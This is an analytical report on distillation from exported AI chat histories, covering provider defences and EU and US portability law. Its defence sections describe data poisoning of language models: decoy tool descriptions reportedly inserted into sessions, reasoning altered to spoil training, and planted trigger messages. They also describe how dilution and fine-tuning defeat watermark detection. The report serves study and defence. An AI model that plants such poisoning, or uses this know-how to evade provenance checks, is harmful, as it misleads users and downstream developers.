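A file of ordinary chats shows none of these signs. Suppose 1,000 people each give a rival a year of their Claude chats. They used their own accounts and payment cards, asked about whatever came up, and didn't coordinate, because nobody was collecting the chats at the time. Anthropic would see 1,000 normal customers and, much later, 1,000 download requests. A sudden jump in downloads might suggest that somebody is paying for the files, but it could also mean that people are switching to another assistant. Coding agents' logs are already on the user's disk, so users can share them without sending the provider a request.

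### Withholding the reasoning

The simplest defence within a conversation's text is to omit part of it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they hide or summarise the model's reasoning. This defence still works fully after export, although a small student model can learn school maths from the summaries. Libon and colleagues report that, according to leaked Claude Code source, Anthropic also summarises what the agent writes between tool calls. According to the same leak, Anthropic's API added descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions, presumably so that a model trained on copied sessions would learn to call tools that don't exist.

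Users can no longer check how the model reached its answer, but they still get the explanation in the reply. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested what happens when a provider removes the explanation too. Jiang had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 10,000 prompts about maths, code and general subjects, applied nine defences to the same replies, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version. The table shows the strongest version of each type of defence.

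| Defence | Student, maths (%) | Student, code (%) | Student, chat (out of 10) | Teacher's own maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Return only the final answer | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |
| Paraphrase freely | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | about 72 |
| Give wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | about 60 |
| Cut replies off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | about 68 |

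Removing the working was the only defence that made much difference to the student, and only in maths. Its coding was unaffected, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem. The student was a capable model from the same family as its teacher, so it may have had little to gain from the replies, which would make every defence look weak.

The teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, a surprisingly large drop given that it had already worked out each answer before the defence removed the working. The removal step may often have damaged or lost the answer as well. If so, a better version would preserve more of the teacher's accuracy and might also weaken the student less, but users would still get answers without explanations.

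### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to leave the reasoning visible but make it poor training material. A model usually has several acceptable choices for its next word, and the method favours those that would do the most harm to a student trained on them. The provider can't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

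`exp( log p_teacher(token) / τ + λ · Δ(token) )`

p_teacher is the probability the teacher gives the token, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much worse the stand-in would become at a chosen task, such as school maths, if it trained on that token. The provider sets the strength, λ. When λ is zero, the teacher writes as usual.

Calculating Δ exactly would require a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues instead estimate Δ by comparing two copies of the stand-in, one altered slightly to make it worse at the task. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, the estimated Δ is positive.

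Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "then" 40%. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "then", their weights become 0.36 and 0.66, which normalise to probabilities of about 36% and 64%. A token with a one-in-a-million chance would remain extremely unlikely, so in principle the text should still make sense.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter teacher model still solved about 70% of the GSM8K maths problems, but training on its reasoning made a Llama student model perform worse than before. Simply making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

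This can make responses worse and slower for honest users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method sometimes makes the teacher switch to another language in the middle of an English maths problem, or insert meaningless fragments, even when the final answer is right. Allouah and colleagues put the overhead of running the stand-in at about 2.9 times the teacher's own running time for the leading existing method, and 1.6 times for a faster one they designed, which also seemed to produce more readable reasoning.

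Dao and colleagues train a small add-on in advance to adjust the teacher's choice of words, so no stand-in has to run while the model generates text. The provider can set the add-on's strength anywhere from zero, which gives the original model, to one. They report that it greatly reduces successful imitation on reasoning benchmarks while keeping the teacher's accuracy and fluency close to normal.

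An export would carry the effects of either method, because both change the wording. But both are designed for long reasoning traces, which exports from commercial assistants mostly lack. Antidistillation sampling also targets a chosen task, so a setting that protects maths would presumably do little to protect the essays and emails that fill most chats. A provider might apply such a defence only to suspicious accounts, leaving unaltered text in ordinary users' exports. Javaheri and colleagues show that defences can look stronger than they are when tested only immediately after distillation.

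### Rewriting the reasoning

Another option is to let the model reason normally and have a second model rewrite its output before the user sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, told the second model to keep the final answer and the general sense but make the reasoning less useful for training. They automated the search for the best instruction by having one model propose candidates, then scoring each by how much it reduced the accuracy of test student models.

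The best instruction cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left them below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. More capable students lost more, perhaps because they learned the spoiled reasoning more thoroughly. Jiang's paraphrasing had no such effect, but it was meant to preserve the content rather than spoil it.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the second model corrected some of its mistakes. A leading AI company probably wouldn't get that benefit. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the second model had 120 billion, whereas a provider protecting its best model has nothing much better to correct it with. Allouah and colleagues also found that rewriting can significantly reduce the quality of the reasoning. Another serious drawback is that users who read the reasoning to check an answer would be reading text deliberately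 altered to mislead models trained on it.

If a provider rewrote the model's reasoning for every user, exports would contain only the rewritten version. Rewriting the reasoning would not affect chats without visible reasoning unless the provider also rewrote the replies.

### Watermarks in ordinary replies

A watermark may show afterwards that someone trained on a reply, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced one in August, to comply with the EU's AI Act. When Claude has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", it normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. Each choice still looks random to a reader, but somebody with the key can check whether a long passage fits the pattern.

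Anthropic says it has seen no effect from the watermark on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. The watermark adds no tokens, so users don't pay more. It is sparser in code and factual statements, where Claude has fewer choices, and it contains nothing that identifies the user.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now carry the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, and states that it applies in the chat app, Claude Code and the API worldwide. The watermark stays in text that people copy elsewhere, so exports should contain it. The detector is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

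Unlike antidistillation sampling, Anthropic's marking applies to all customers' replies, not just those of suspected distillers, so a student model trained on exported chats will have trained on marked text.

### Finding the mark in a student

A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the pattern. An older type of watermark makes this easiest to see. The key and the previous two tokens divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the teacher slightly favours green. A model that never trained on the teacher's text should choose green about half the time. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use the formula

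`p = exp( −2n (g − 0.5)² )`

where n is the number of places tested, g is the student's average probability of choosing green, and p is an upper limit on the chance that an innocent model would show such an excess. With 8,000 places and g at 52%, p is 0.0017, which is strong evidence. If the student had trained on a more diluted mixture and g were only 51%, p would be 0.20, which proves nothing.

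Xu and colleagues strengthen the pattern by favouring green tokens to which a stand-in student model already assigns high probability, since a real student will learn those most easily. At the same level of teacher accuracy on GSM8K, this lowered p from 0.09 to 0.01. They also tested the method on dialogue and code. Strong marks make the teacher less accurate, though. In their experiment on mixed training data, the marked teacher solved 52% of the maths problems, while Ma and colleagues measured 89% for the same model without a mark. Xu and colleagues therefore expect providers to mark only responses to suspicious requests, which would leave most exports unmarked.

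Ma and colleagues tried a different kind of mark, a message of the form "trigger = target" that their rewriter planted in 10% of the reasoning traces. They later asked the student models about the trigger. With five questions, they identified every Llama-3.1-8B student with no false alarms. For a smaller Llama model, they identified 55% of students with five questions and 99% with twenty. Users would find an odd statement in one trace out of ten. The researchers assumed that a student copies a single teacher, so it isn't clear how well the message would survive in a pool of exports from several assistants.

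*Watermark Basins*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, reports the most extensive tests. The researchers calculate how training on a suspect model's replies would change the weights of a small model of their own, instead of counting tokens. They subtract the changes that unmarked models' replies also produce, then compare what is left with the effect of text marked with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. The chance that the real key would match best by accident is one in 1,000.

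With the simplest watermark and a threshold set for one false accusation per 1,000 innocent models, this method identified 79% of 1,200 student models of 24 types, compared with 29% for the previous method. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. Most of the students this method missed had failed to learn the task. The next table uses the three-token watermark and a looser threshold of one false accusation per 100, so a result of 1% is no better than chance.

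| What the researchers tested | Students identified |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B students trained only on marked maths reasoning | 99% |
| The same with SynthID, the method behind Claude's watermark | 96% |
| After further RL | 93–100% |
| After light compression | 94–99% |
| After further fine-tuning on unmarked multilingual maths | 4% |
| After further fine-tuning on unmarked general reasoning | 1% |
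| At least 75% of the training text marked | More than 90% |
| At most 10% of the training text marked | About 1% |
| Maths students tested on chat prompts | 1% |

Mixing marked text with other text matters most for exports. A year of Claude chats downloaded in December 2026 will contain many replies that predate the watermark, and a recipient will probably combine them with ChatGPT and Gemini exports and its own data. Every provider uses a different key, so one company's marked text could easily be less than a tenth of the total. Detection should improve as histories contain more marked replies, but combining chats from several assistants will still dilute each company's mark.

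Chang and colleagues also trained their student models on maths, and they found the watermark reliably only when they asked about similar maths. Ordinary chats cover many subjects, so a provider would have to guess which ones the recipient had kept. No one seems to have published a test for Claude's watermark in a model trained on exported chats.

The mark disappears less easily from the student's weights than from its replies. An existing test that uses the weights and the original training text still identified at least 95% of students after further fine-tuning. A provider rarely has either, but it could download both if the student's weights are public and the student was trained on a published collection of agent logs.

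Even a clear result shows only that the student trained on the provider's text, not whether that text came from a query campaign, an export or a public web page. The recipient may also have had the right to use it.

### Protecting the text or giving users a faithful copy

A provider could shorten, rewrite or corrupt replies only when it prepares the download, so that people who never export anything are unaffected. But users expect an export to match what they saw on the screen. Someone who went back to an exported tax calculation might find the answer without the working, or with a mistake that wasn't in the original, and they would take that mistake with them if they moved to another assistant. In Jiang's tests, the only change that substantially hindered the student model was one that removed something people need.

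If a provider degrades its original replies, the export still matches what the user saw, but every user gets worse answers. Two other defences keep the export faithful without making the answers worse. The provider can hide the model's reasoning, which the export can then omit because the user never saw it, or add a watermark that doesn't affect quality. Both are already in use, but neither stops a recipient from training on the final replies.

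| Defence | What it detects or degrades | Does it survive export? | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and traffic monitoring | Detects coordinated accounts and repeated prompts | No | Extra checks for some accounts |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Withholds some or all of the reasoning | Yes | Harder to check how the model reached an answer |
| Returning only final answers | Degrades learning of maths, but not code | Yes | No explanations; teacher's maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6% |
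| Antidistillation sampling | Degrades learning from reasoning traces | Yes, if applied to ordinary chats | Lower accuracy, some garbled reasoning, slower replies |
| Trained add-on (Dao and colleagues) | Degrades learning from reasoning traces | Yes, if applied to ordinary chats | Reportedly small |
| Trace rewriting | Degrades learning from reasoning traces | Yes, if the export includes the rewritten traces | Less trustworthy reasoning; a second model to run |
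| Planted messages | Detects students | Yes, but untested with several teachers | Odd statements in a tenth of traces |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | Detects students | Only if applied to ordinary chats; fades when mixed | Lower accuracy at strong settings |
| Watermark on all replies | Detects students | Yes, but fades with mixing and further fine-tuning | No measured loss of quality |

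## Whether portability law covers the AI's side of the conversation

A provider could also protect its replies by leaving them out of the export. In the EU, it would first have to consider the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to take some of their personal data to another company. The UK has kept the same right. This right clearly covers most of what users tell an assistant about themselves, but probably not most of what the assistant writes back.

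### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 of the GDPR, *Right to data portability*, lets people receive personal data about themselves that they have "provided" to a company, in a structured and machine-readable format, and pass it on to another company "without hindrance". Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. The right applies only when the company processes the data by automated means, as every AI service does, and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them.

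An individual's ChatGPT account involves such a contract, so this last condition is usually easy to meet. Whether it is met is less clear for people who use an assistant through their employer, because the employer made the contract. Article 20 also excludes data that a company processes only because the law requires it, such as the data a bank uses to check for money laundering.

Most of the disagreement is about the word "provided". The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), written by the EU's data-protection regulators and revised in 2017, interpret it broadly. They count as provided both what people enter themselves, such as an address, and what a company observes while they use its service, such as a search history or the heartbeat data from a wearable device, but not what the company infers from this information, such as a credit score or "the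 outcome of an assessment regarding the health of a user".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the regulators' current body, has endorsed the guidelines, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. 7wData's *European Commission, experts uneasy over WP29 data portability interpretation* reports that the European Commission wrote to the regulators in 2017, apparently worried that they had read the article too broadly. A court that shared this worry might exclude observed data too.

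### One conversation, line by line

Suppose a user in Spain tells ChatGPT that she is 52 and her fasting blood sugar was 118 mg/dL, and asks what this means. ChatGPT repeats her age and the reading, then adds that she may have prediabetes. She also asks for a Python function to convert such readings to mmol/L, and ChatGPT writes one that divides by 18.

| Part of the conversation | Her personal data? | Did she provide it? | Covered by Article 20? |
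|---|---|---|---|
| Her age and reading in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sentence that repeats them | Yes | The facts, but not the sentence | The facts are; the wording is doubtful |
| The suggestion of prediabetes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| The Python function | Probably not | No | No |

Few lawyers would dispute the first row. In the second, OpenAI could argue that it met its obligation by exporting the prompt, which already contains both facts. The user could answer that the guidelines let companies leave out only data they have inferred or derived, and that repeating a number doesn't count as inferring or deriving it.

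The suggestion of prediabetes is close to the guidelines' example of a health assessment. Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, reviewed each of the GDPR's rights and concluded that Article 20 "likely" doesn't extend to inferred data. But a company usually calculates a credit score for its own purposes, while this user asked for the assessment and has already read it. Under the guidelines, a webmail service should hand over incoming emails too, even though other people wrote them. Her lawyer could argue that a chat history is a similar record of her activity.

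OpenAI could reply that a webmail service only stores emails, whereas OpenAI's model wrote this sentence, and that the guidelines exclude data the company creates. Under the current guidelines, OpenAI seems to have the better argument.

The function is the same for everybody. Custers and Vrabec give the example that 55% of teenagers are gamers, which isn't personal data until somebody applies it to John, a teenager. By the same reasoning, the function would be personal data if ChatGPT had written the user's name and readings into it. Real conversations often mix personal and impersonal data like this, and IIPRD's *Data Portability and AI* notes that it can be hard to tell which data from a chat are personal. The user could also argue that her request for the function is part of her activity log. It probably is, but OpenAI could export the request without the function.

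Her legal claim therefore tends to be strongest for the data that is least useful to a competitor. A student model can learn from the function and from a general explanation of blood sugar, but it learns nothing useful from her age.

According to the guidelines, data that a new company receives through a portability request can count as data the person provided to that company. If she uploads her ChatGPT history to a second assistant, she has provided the sentence about prediabetes herself, and Article 20 could cover it the next time she switches. Article 20 still wouldn't cover the function, which isn't personal data at either company.

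All of this assumes that the provider is the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data and must answer requests. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an opinion from Hamburg's data-protection authority under which a chatbot's provider might not have to answer requests about prompts and replies. Private users are often exempt from the GDPR, so IAPP warns that nobody might be responsible.

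### The right of access

Article 15 gives people a separate right to see the personal data a company holds about them. It applies whatever the company's legal reason for processing the data, and it isn't limited to data the person provided. The user in the example could therefore ask for the suggestion of prediabetes under Article 15 even if Article 20 doesn't cover it. The ICO, the British regulator, makes the same distinction in *Right to data portability* and adds that a company should include inferred data if someone requesting a transfer clearly wants it too.

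Article 15 is less convenient than Article 20 for switching services. Legiscope's *GDPR Article 20* explains that under Article 15, the company can answer in any intelligible form, and the person can't require it to send the data directly to a competitor. Under both articles, the company has one month to respond, which it can extend to three in complex cases.

People who never used the chatbot also have a right of access. If a manager pastes an employee's performance review into a prompt, the employee may be entitled to see it. According to National Law Review (2023), companies may have to provide prompts containing the requester's personal data, unless they have already deleted the prompts or given the requester the same data from another record.

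Custers and Vrabec conclude that Article 15 covers inferred data only "partially", because the GDPR also protects trade secrets. A hidden reasoning trace would be a difficult case. If OpenAI stored the trace in the example, and the trace included a guess that the user was anxious about her health, that guess would be personal data. OpenAI could perhaps disclose the guess and keep the rest of the trace secret. Article 15 doesn't cover the Python function either, so neither right gives users a complete copy of an ordinary chat history.

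### Trade secrets and other people's data

Under Article 20(4), portability must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which can include trade secrets and intellectual property under the guidelines. But a company can't refuse a whole request on these grounds, and a business risk isn't enough to justify a refusal. The company should find a way to send the data without the secret. An AI provider could, for example, remove its system prompt from an export and keep the user's messages.

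Chats also contain information about other people, such as a colleague's email that the user wants help answering. The guidelines still allow the user to receive this information, and recommend tools for leaving out other people's data. A company that receives the export may not use the colleague's data for its own purposes. The guidelines give marketing as an example, but training a commercial model would also be such a purpose.

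### Whether an output restriction can limit the right

The guidelines wouldn't allow a provider to refuse an export because the user plans to give it to a competitor. They state that a company should not reject a request because of "another contractual right", such as an unpaid debt or a trade conflict with the user. If OpenAI closed the Spanish user's account because she had moved her data to a rival, she could argue that the closure was a hindrance under Article 20.

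Article 20 protects the transfer of data but doesn't give anyone the right to train a model on it. Under the guidelines, people may not use the portability right to misuse information through an unfair practice or to violate intellectual property. A contract can therefore still restrict what the user does with the replies after the transfer.

The two also overlap little, since output restrictions apply to the model's replies and Article 20 mostly covers what the user wrote. They conflict only when a reply contains data she provided, such as her blood-sugar reading, and in that case the statutory right should prevail. OpenAI's European terms seem consistent with this, since they are not intended to limit consumers' statutory rights. Article 20 gives her no right to the Python function, so it doesn't conflict with the contract there.

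### The Digital Markets Act

A second EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), has a portability rule that is broader but binds far fewer companies. The law applies to "core platform services", such as search engines and social networks, when a gatekeeper provides them (EUR-Lex, *Digital Markets Act*, 2022). Gatekeepers are very large companies that the European Commission has designated.

Article 6(9), reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, lets users move data that they provided or that was "generated through the activity of the end user". The rule mentions neither personal data nor consent. If it applied to ChatGPT, the user could argue that her request had generated the Python function. OpenAI could answer that its model had generated it, and the wording doesn't settle the matter.

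Gatekeepers must also give users, and any third party a user authorises, free, continuous, real-time access to the data. This would be more useful to a competitor than a ChatGPT export, which starts to go out of date as soon as OpenAI creates it. With users' permission, the competitor could receive replies from a new model on the day of its release.

No AI assistant appears to be subject to Article 6(9) so far. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists seven gatekeepers with 23 services, none of which is an assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Google, Meta and Microsoft are, but for services such as Google Search, WhatsApp and Windows. The Commission is monitoring AI features inside the designated services, so Article 6(9) may cover an AI-written answer in Google Search even though it doesn't cover the same answer in the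 separate Gemini app.

The DMA has a category for virtual assistants, which it defines as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and on that basis provides access to other services or controls physical devices. Legislators had Alexa and Siri in mind, but the law firm Hausfeld argues in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that the definition could include ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot that only writes text fits the definition poorly, but assistants increasingly do things that fit it much better, such as booking a table or searching a user's email.

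A white paper by ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, emphasises that the Commission can't designate a company for its AI service alone, however large it grows, unless the service fits one of the existing categories. The Commission decided in April not to seek changes to the law, but promised to "further assess" whether some AI services are virtual assistants. Even if it designated an AI service this month, the provider would have six months to comply.

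On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The decision concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI now has to assess risks, undergo audits and publish reports, but the designation doesn't give users a new right to move their chats. It might help the Commission argue that ChatGPT is also a search engine under the DMA, but that would require a separate decision.

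The Commission and the EDPB are also preparing joint guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact, including on portability. Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reported in May that they expected to publish the final version by the end of the year.

### American state law

Utah has gone furthest towards a new kind of portability right for social media. The definitions in the *Utah Digital Choice Act* (published by Utah LexGraph), which has been in force since 1 July 2026, cover the exchange of a user's data between social media services through open technical standards. The data include the "social graph", a record of the person's connections and interactions within such a service. An ordinary conversation with Claude or ChatGPT isn't part of a social graph, but a conversation with an assistant built into a social network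 might be, since it is arguably an interaction within the service.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), or HB 438, would have required companies that run companion chatbots to comply with the state's Consumer Privacy Act. That act lets people obtain a portable copy of personal data they previously provided to a company, which, as with Article 20, wouldn't clearly have covered the chatbot's replies. Ungovr, a site that tracks AI legislation, reports that the bill passed the House 68 to 1 but didn't get through the Senate before the session ended.

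Some other states define personal information more broadly. Custers and Vrabec note that privacy laws in California, Colorado and Washington treat inferred data as personal information more explicitly than the GDPR does. A Californian with the same blood-sugar reading might therefore have a stronger claim to the sentence about prediabetes, though the broader definition wouldn't help them claim the function. Several states have also proposed laws like Utah's Digital Choice Act, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability*.

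### What companies offer beyond the law

OpenAI and Anthropic include the replies in their exports anyway, and don't limit the feature to Europeans. Their exports also contain general answers and code, which Article 20 probably doesn't cover. Anthropic also exports Claude's "memories" of the user, although the guidelines exclude profiles that a company creates to personalise its service.

The companies offer less than the GDPR describes on direct transfers. Article 20 lets people have their data sent directly from one company to another where this is technically feasible, but the Data Transfer Initiative reports that direct transfer is still rare. It doubts that AI companies can plausibly blame technical difficulty. However, the GDPR doesn't require them to build compatible systems, so a provider could still claim that a particular transfer isn't feasible.

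| | What EU law requires | What ChatGPT and Claude users get |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in the user's messages | A machine-readable copy | Included in the export |
| Inferences about the user in replies | Access under Article 15; probably not portability | Included in the export |
| General answers and code | Probably nothing | Included in the export |
| Direct transfer to a competitor | Required where technically feasible | Rarely available |

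OpenAI could probably remove most general answers and code from its European exports without breaking Article 20. But it would have to separate them from replies that contain personal data, perhaps sentence by sentence, and users would receive many questions without answers. Exporting everything is simpler and makes the file more useful.

The receiving company has even more freedom, because the guidelines don't require any company to accept a transfer. Google's import tool, for instance, isn't available in the European countries where these rights apply.

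## How portability rules could limit training by recipients

Legislators didn't write these portability laws with distillation in mind, and none of the laws specifically addresses whether a company that receives an export may train a model on the assistant's replies. A new rule could shorten the export, restrict how recipients use it, require checks on who receives it, or limit how many exports one company can combine.

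Three cases help compare these options. In the first, a ChatGPT user switches to Gemini and wants to bring two years of conversations along. In the second, a programmer publishes her Claude Code logs so that anyone can study or train on them. In the third, an AI company pays 100,000 people for their chat exports. At the illustrative figure of 120 usable exchanges per export, that company would get 12 million exchanges, three-quarters of the total that Anthropic's February report attributed to three Chinese companies.

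### Leaving out the AI's replies

The most direct restriction would be to export only what the user wrote. The company with 100,000 exports would then have none of ChatGPT's replies to imitate. It would still have the users' questions and complaints, and could use its own model to answer them, as Feuer and Hegde did with WildChat. That might improve the company's model without copying OpenAI's.

This protection would make the exported history less useful to the person switching to Gemini. The history would contain the question about a tax form but not the answer, and follow-ups such as "make the second one shorter" would make no sense. The person could copy important replies by hand, but that would be tedious, and impractical for two years of chats.

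The programmer would notice no change, because Claude Code has already written the replies to her disk. To close this gap, Anthropic would have to encrypt or delete logs on its customers' computers, and customers would lose the record that lets them check what the agent did.

The Data Transfer Initiative, the nonprofit behind the common format for conversation exports, wants exports to include the assistant's replies. *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, by the initiative's director, Riley (2025), defines personal data to cover "responses generated by an AI service and provided to a user". This definition is much broader than the usual reading of the GDPR's Article 20, but it excludes training data and model weights.

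Users can also shorten an export with a tool such as the Center for Democracy and Technology's Selective Memory, so the user, rather than the provider, decides what to remove.

### Moving only a summary

A rule could instead require providers to transfer only a summary of the old assistant's information about the user, like the one Anthropic's import tool accepts. Gemini would receive details of the new user's job and preferences, but the user couldn't search or continue old conversations. The rule would again not affect the programmer's logs.

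The summaries would be almost useless for distillation. The buyer would have profiles of 100,000 people, which an advertiser might want more than a model developer would. This option therefore protects the provider better than it protects the user's privacy.

A summary may also work less well in a different assistant. The Data Transfer Initiative's *future of AI portability* (2025) warns that the same data can lead different models to make different inferences and behave differently. With the full history, the new assistant could write its own summary, and the user could correct it against the original conversations. The organisation has welcomed Anthropic's experiments with memory transfers but hopes that Claude and ChatGPT will continue to offer raw exports as well.

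Legislators would also have to define "memory" carefully. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes that assistants make memory portable, with security modelled on open banking. The memory hub it describes could hold conversations and tool logs as well as summaries, so a portability law that defined memory this broadly would cover nearly everything a recipient needs to imitate the original assistant.

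### The EU's ban on competing products

By contrast, the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets people move data but restricts what recipients may build with it. Owners of connected products, such as cars, tractors and smart thermostats, have a right to the data that their use generates and can have it sent to another company. According to the text on EUR-Lex, neither the owner nor the recipient may use this data to develop a competing connected product, and the owner may not share it with others for that purpose.

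A farmer can therefore send her tractor's data to an independent repair firm, but a rival manufacturer can't use it to design a competing tractor. Legislators wanted this ban to protect manufacturers' incentive to invest in products with sensors. They left services out because they thought including them would discourage innovation, so the repair firm may compete with the manufacturer's own repair service.

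The recipient may use the data only for purposes it has agreed with the user. If the recipient builds a competing product anyway, the manufacturer can demand that the recipient erase the data and pay compensation. It can also demand that the recipient stop selling the product if the misuse risks significant harm or the demand is otherwise proportionate.

None of this applies to an ordinary chat export. The relevant chapter excludes content, and it covers virtual assistants only when they interact with a connected product. A record of somebody asking a voice assistant to dim the lights might qualify, but a conversation about an essay wouldn't. The details may change, since the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which are marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025).

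The Data Act's separate rules on switching between cloud providers look more like a right to a chat export. They define exportable data as a customer's "input and output data", including data that the customer's use helped to generate, but exclude providers' trade secrets and intellectual property. The ban on competing products doesn't cover this data. However, the rules apply to services that offer access to a shared pool of computing resources, and it is doubtful that a consumer chatbot does.

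Legislators could still copy the ban for AI, but it would be much stricter in that market. Most companies that receive a tractor's data want to repair the tractor or advise its owner, whereas the obvious destination for a chat history is another assistant, which nearly always competes with the first. The rule would therefore have to let the new assistant use the history to help the user, and forbid only training on it by the assistant's developer.

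With that distinction, the person switching to Gemini would keep everything. The buyer of 100,000 exports couldn't train a rival chatbot on the replies, whatever the sellers had agreed to. The programmer could publish her logs for research but not to help others train a competing coding agent, which would probably rule out Trace Commons in its present form. Anthropic would have the most to gain from such a rule, because it would extend to everyone a restriction that now binds only customers by contract.

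### Limits on secondary use in American open banking

Open banking lets people share their account data with other companies, such as the maker of a budgeting app. US rules limit what those companies may do with the data, whether or not they compete with the bank. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, the app's maker may collect, use and keep only the data reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data don't count as part of that service.

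The customer's permission lasts at most a year unless they renew it, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If the app's maker passes the data to another company, it must require that company by contract to respect the same limits.

These limits would be useful for chat histories, which often contain more sensitive information than a bank statement. But the rule also permits uses that are reasonably necessary "to improve the product or service the consumer requested". Google could argue that training on imported chats improves Gemini. A rule for AI would have to state whether training counts as improvement, or the exception could allow most of what the rule was meant to prevent.

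The wording also seems to allow people to sell their own data. It stops a budgeting app from adding a sale to its service, but someone who signs up with a data broker has requested the sale itself. The rule governs companies that customers authorise to collect data for them, so it fits direct transfers better than a file the user downloads and uploads somewhere else.

For now, nobody is enforcing these limits. The CFPB finalised the rule in October 2024 and reopened it in August 2025. Its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked for comments on four issues, including who may act for a consumer and whether banks may charge for access. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, according to Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*. When the first compliance deadline passed on 1 April 2026, the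 rule existed "on paper, but not in practice", according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

In August 2026, the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review without publishing it, and it doesn't appear to have published it since. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB is moving to lift the ban on fees. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) predicts that the obligations on companies that receive the data will survive in some form.

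### Full exports with separate consent for training

A portability rule for AI could let users export everything but forbid recipients to train on it unless the user agrees separately. This would change industry practice. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some didn't.

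The person switching to Gemini would lose nothing under this rule, because Google could still display and search the old conversations. It would need clear consent before training on them. Many people never change a default setting, so Google would probably get far less training data from imports than it does now. The programmer could give her consent in the notice she publishes with her logs. Collections that researchers assembled without asking for consent, such as the SpecStory exports on GitHub, would be harder to justify as training data.

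A rule requiring users' consent would hardly affect a company that buys 100,000 exports. The company would put the consent in the purchase contract, and most people who had decided to sell their chats would sign. The rule protects users' privacy, but users have little reason to refuse consent in order to protect OpenAI. Legislators could also require OpenAI's consent, but then OpenAI could decide which of its competitors may train on the data.

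Enforcement would also be difficult. If a user withdraws consent, the recipient can delete the file, but its model has already been trained on it. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete algorithms as well as the personal data used to train them. A regulator would hesitate to order the same for a major model because of a few imported histories. Recipients could reduce the problem by storing imported chats separately and recording which ones they select for training, so an inspector could check before training begins.

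The rule could also favour the original provider. OpenAI may train on a user's conversations by default, while Google would need explicit permission to train on the same conversations after an import. To avoid favouring established companies, legislators would have to require both to get the same consent. That would be a much bigger reform than a portability rule, and all six companies in the study would have reason to oppose it.

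### Checking who receives the data

Another option is to vet recipients before a provider sends them any data. The Data Transfer Initiative is testing this approach with a trust registry for companies that receive personal data through direct transfers. The initiative checks whether a company will store the data securely and avoid abusing it, and whether its consent forms accurately describe what it will do. The pilot was nearly finished in March 2026, and the initiative is now working to extend the registry to transfers between AI services.

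Vetting is one of five principles that Riley proposes for AI portability. Users should be able to download their personal data or have it sent directly to another service. This right should cover data used to personalise the assistant, but not the model itself. Services should use open technical standards, accept transfers in both directions, and not impose "unduly restrictive terms on data interfaces". The vetting principle is that both sides of a direct transfer should check each other's security and privacy practices.

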